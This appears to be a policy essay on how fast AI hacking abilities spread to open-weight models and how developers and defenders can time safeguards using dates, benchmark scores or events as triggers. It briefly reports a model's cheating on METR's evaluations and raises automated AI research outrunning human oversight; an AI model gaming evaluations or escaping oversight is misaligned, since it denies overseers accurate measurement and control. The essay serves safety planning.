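The length of the delay depends on what counts as catching up. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights by the end of the month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps in April and the best US models now averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench,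 Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack in the test, while the leading models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 was therefore three months behind by first success and further behind in reliability, though a criminal who can try many targets may need only an occasional success.

GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, one with similar hacking ability would arrive between January and April 2027. With the 2025 delay of 6 to 10 months, it would arrive between March and July.

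AISI warns that its result is "not predictive" of whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched all came out before those jumps, and Astra is better still. The delay could be longer if Astra's gains came from something that is hard to copy or needs a lot of computing power. It could be shorter if the gap keeps narrowing, and anyone who stole a closed model's weights could use the model immediately.

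Help Net Security reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh used a delay of 4 to 6 months to conclude that open models with abilities comparable to Astra's would "likely" appear during 2027. If he used "likely" as the NCSC's formal assessments do, his forecast leaves a considerable chance that such models won't appear that year.

An organisation planning in December 2026 has only a month until January, the earliest date, so only quick measures can be in place by then. Much of the NCSC's advice can be followed quickly. Organisations can remove systems from the internet that don't need to be there, put others behind a company VPN, protect administrators' accounts, and add a second login step where passkeys aren't possible. Continuous monitoring and tested plans for isolating and restoring systems usually take longer. Replacing old equipment can take years, so the NCSC tells organisations to take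 internet-facing systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them. Until those systems are offline, organisations should assume that an attacker may already be inside.

### The EU's forecasting duty

Developers that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) have to forecast their own progress. They divide each severe risk into tiers and estimate, for each one, when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. The estimates can be time ranges or probability distributions, and can draw on surveys, combined forecasts and work with other developers. Developers also have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

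Counting back from an early date requires a probability distribution, but the Code doesn't require developers to give one. If a developer gave a narrow range around its best guess, it would be hard to judge how early to start. Developers also have to describe, in general terms, which safeguards they would need at each tier, but the list of required contents doesn't include how long those safeguards take to build. With both the distribution and the build times, a regulator could check by subtraction whether the developer had started in time.

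The method is also largely up to the developer. The Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on what that is. Two developers with equally advanced models could therefore report very different dates because they used different methods.

Developers must review their frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. If horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow almost sixfold between annual reviews. Developers must review sooner if they have reason to believe their framework is no longer adequate, for example because a model's abilities are likely to change materially. For fast-moving risks, this condition matters more than the yearly deadline.

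The developers give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework, but that doesn't make the estimates public. METR (2025) released a sample framework with a section for "Estimated timelines to higher tiers", but it is a template and doesn't forecast any real company's progress. OpenAI has a public target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, but the target doesn't refer to a risk tier. Its December 2025 statement about planning for the High level in hacking comes closer to an estimate of when a tier will be reached. The statement contained no date, but it was useful because OpenAI first treated a model as High two months later.

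Confidential estimates can still help the AI Office, but outsiders can't check their accuracy. A developer that always expected the next tier to be two years away could be wrong repeatedly without the public finding out.

### Dates, scores and events as triggers

A plan needs a *trigger*, something observable that sets off an agreed action. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer or government states in advance what it will do if a condition is met. In the earlier example, the simplest trigger is a date, with work on the safeguard starting in month 4. A developer could instead use a score, and commit to starting when the best model's horizon reaches a certain length.

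A planner can find that length by counting back in doublings instead of months. Six months is 2.4 doublings at the fast rate of one every 2.5 months, and 2.4 doublings below 48 hours is about nine hours. The full commitment could be: "If a model's horizon reaches nine hours, we will start building the safeguard. If a model reaches 48 hours before the safeguard is ready, we will not release it."

| Doubling time | Models reach 48 hours | Months the safeguard is idle, starting in month 4 | Start with the nine-hour trigger | Months the safeguard is idle with the nine-hour trigger |
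|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | Month 10 | 0 | Month 4 | 0 |
| 4 months | Month 16 | 6 | Month 6 | 4 |
| 8 months | Month 32 | 22 | Month 13 | 13 |

Starting at a set score gives the same protection as starting on a set date if progress is fast, and wastes much less if progress is slow, because the developer waits until the models have improved. But the calculation assumes that somebody measures the horizon continuously. If results arrive two months late, the developer has to start at a horizon of about five hours instead of nine.

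Capability can also jump past a trigger from one model to the next. The first model to solve Zero Energy did so in every completed run, so a plan to act once models solved a quarter of attempts would have given no warning. Scores can be ambiguous too. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from well below a 48-hour limit to far above it, depending on how METR counted cheating. An if-then commitment should therefore specify the test, the token budget, who measures, and what happens if the result is unclear.

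Real events are harder to dispute, but harmful ones come too late to serve as triggers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that separate AI-assisted attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. According to Engadget, an AI-powered hack took down some of the UK Department for Work and Pensions' online services for days. An organisation that had decided to act only after the first such attack on a government would now have no lead time.

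A better event comes earlier in the chain, such as a closed model first breaking into a hardened network. The ability then takes time to spread, and defenders can prepare during this *adaptation period*. If the period lasts at least four months, they can wait for the event before starting any measure that takes less than four months. A longer project has to start before the event, based on a score or a date. A hospital that needs 18 months to replace an old system probably can't wait for either a score or an event, but it can wait to disconnect a server, which takes an afternoon.

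Planners can also combine triggers and act on whichever comes first. This gives some protection against a failed test or a bad forecast, but causes more false alarms. It helps less against a sudden jump in ability, which can go from below the trigger score to well above it before the forecast date.

### Are the dates too uncertain to plan by?

Forecasters have often been wrong about AI, and this uncertainty is a reason to start earlier. If the forecast in the example had run from month 14 to month 18 instead of from month 10 to month 32, with the same median, the developer could have waited until month 8. A planner who believes that nothing is known about the date should put the early end of the range very close to the present. Someone who refuses to use any date and doesn't start is still forecasting that the crossing is more than one lead time away.

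The objection is stronger against the 10th percentile, the part of the forecast with the least evidence. A planner can check how much that matters by varying the fast doubling time. If it were 2 months instead of 2.5, work would have to start in month 2, and if it were 3 months, in month 6. People who disagree about the doubling time within this range can still agree to start within the next half-year.

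People might disagree about which level is dangerous. If models become dangerous at a horizon of 24 hours instead of 48, only three doublings remain, the early date moves to month 7.5, and the developer has to start within two months. Measuring horizons more precisely wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the dangerous level depends on what attackers can do with a model and how well their targets are defended.

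### Would general resilience be enough?

Good defences are useful whenever the danger arrives. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC's annual review found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh acknowledges that none of his advice is new and that the necessary tools and standards already exist, but says the advice is now more urgent.

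Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* describes an April 2026 letter from British ministers that supports this view. The ministers warned that AI's hacking ability was doubling roughly every four months; previously, it had doubled every eight months. They told companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain a basic security certificate and sign up for the NCSC's early warnings. All three steps would have been just as sensible if the doubling time had still been eight months.

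The argument is right for measures this cheap, and debating the date would only delay them. But organisations have limited money and staff, so the date affects what they should do about expensive measures. Suppose the hospital with the old system plans to replace it in 18 months. If capable open-weight models are five years away, the hospital can wait. If they could arrive by April, isolating the system now is probably worthwhile, even though the hospital will soon replace it.

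Resilience also has to keep up with attackers. Patching within days may be enough against human attackers but too slow against an AI that can turn a newly published flaw into an attack within hours. In its earlier assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC judged that keeping pace with frontier AI would "almost certainly" be critical to resilience over the next decade. An organisation can't keep pace without some expectation of what frontier AI will be able to do.

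Relying on resilience makes less sense outside hacking. A company can restore its files from a backup, but there is no comparable way to recover from automated AI research that outruns human oversight. Safeguards against that have to be ready beforehand, so they depend more on forecasts.

### Does competition make triggers useless?

A developer that stops at a trigger may fall behind competitors, and the dangerous ability may arrive anyway. This is roughly why Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. Restricting one company's model for a year would also achieve little if a free open-weight model matched it in two months. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 came out about two months after Claude Opus 4.5. In an independent evaluation cited by Lawfare, Kimi was competitive on structured hacking tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

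This is a serious problem for triggers that require a developer to stop, but much less so for triggers that require it to start building something. Designing a monitoring system early takes money and some researchers' time, but it doesn't give competitors months to catch up. It also makes a pause less likely to be needed. In the example, a developer that waits until models reach 48 hours has to pause for six months, far longer than OpenAI's two pauses, which totalled 25 days. If it starts in month 4, it has about a 90% chance of avoiding a pause. Starting early also makes a promise to pause more credible, because the company probably won't have to pause for long.

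Defenders don't compete with each other as developers do, since a bank that patches its systems early loses nothing to a bank that patches late. But they should plan for an earlier date when several developers are competing, because they are exposed as soon as any one developer's model reaches attackers. If each of three developers had a 10% chance of crossing the capability threshold before month 10, and the chances were independent, there would be a 27% chance that at least one had crossed by then. Developers use similar methods and chips, so the chances are correlated and the true figure is somewhere between 10% and 27%. A defender who wants to keep the risk at 10% therefore has to plan for a date before month 10.

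Governments can reduce the competitive disadvantage by giving every developer the same trigger, as the EU could do for companies that sell there. This doesn't help with a developer outside their jurisdiction that publishes its model's weights. Nobody can reverse such a release, so a trigger for open-weight models has to take effect before release, and defenders elsewhere need their own measures ready in case it doesn't.
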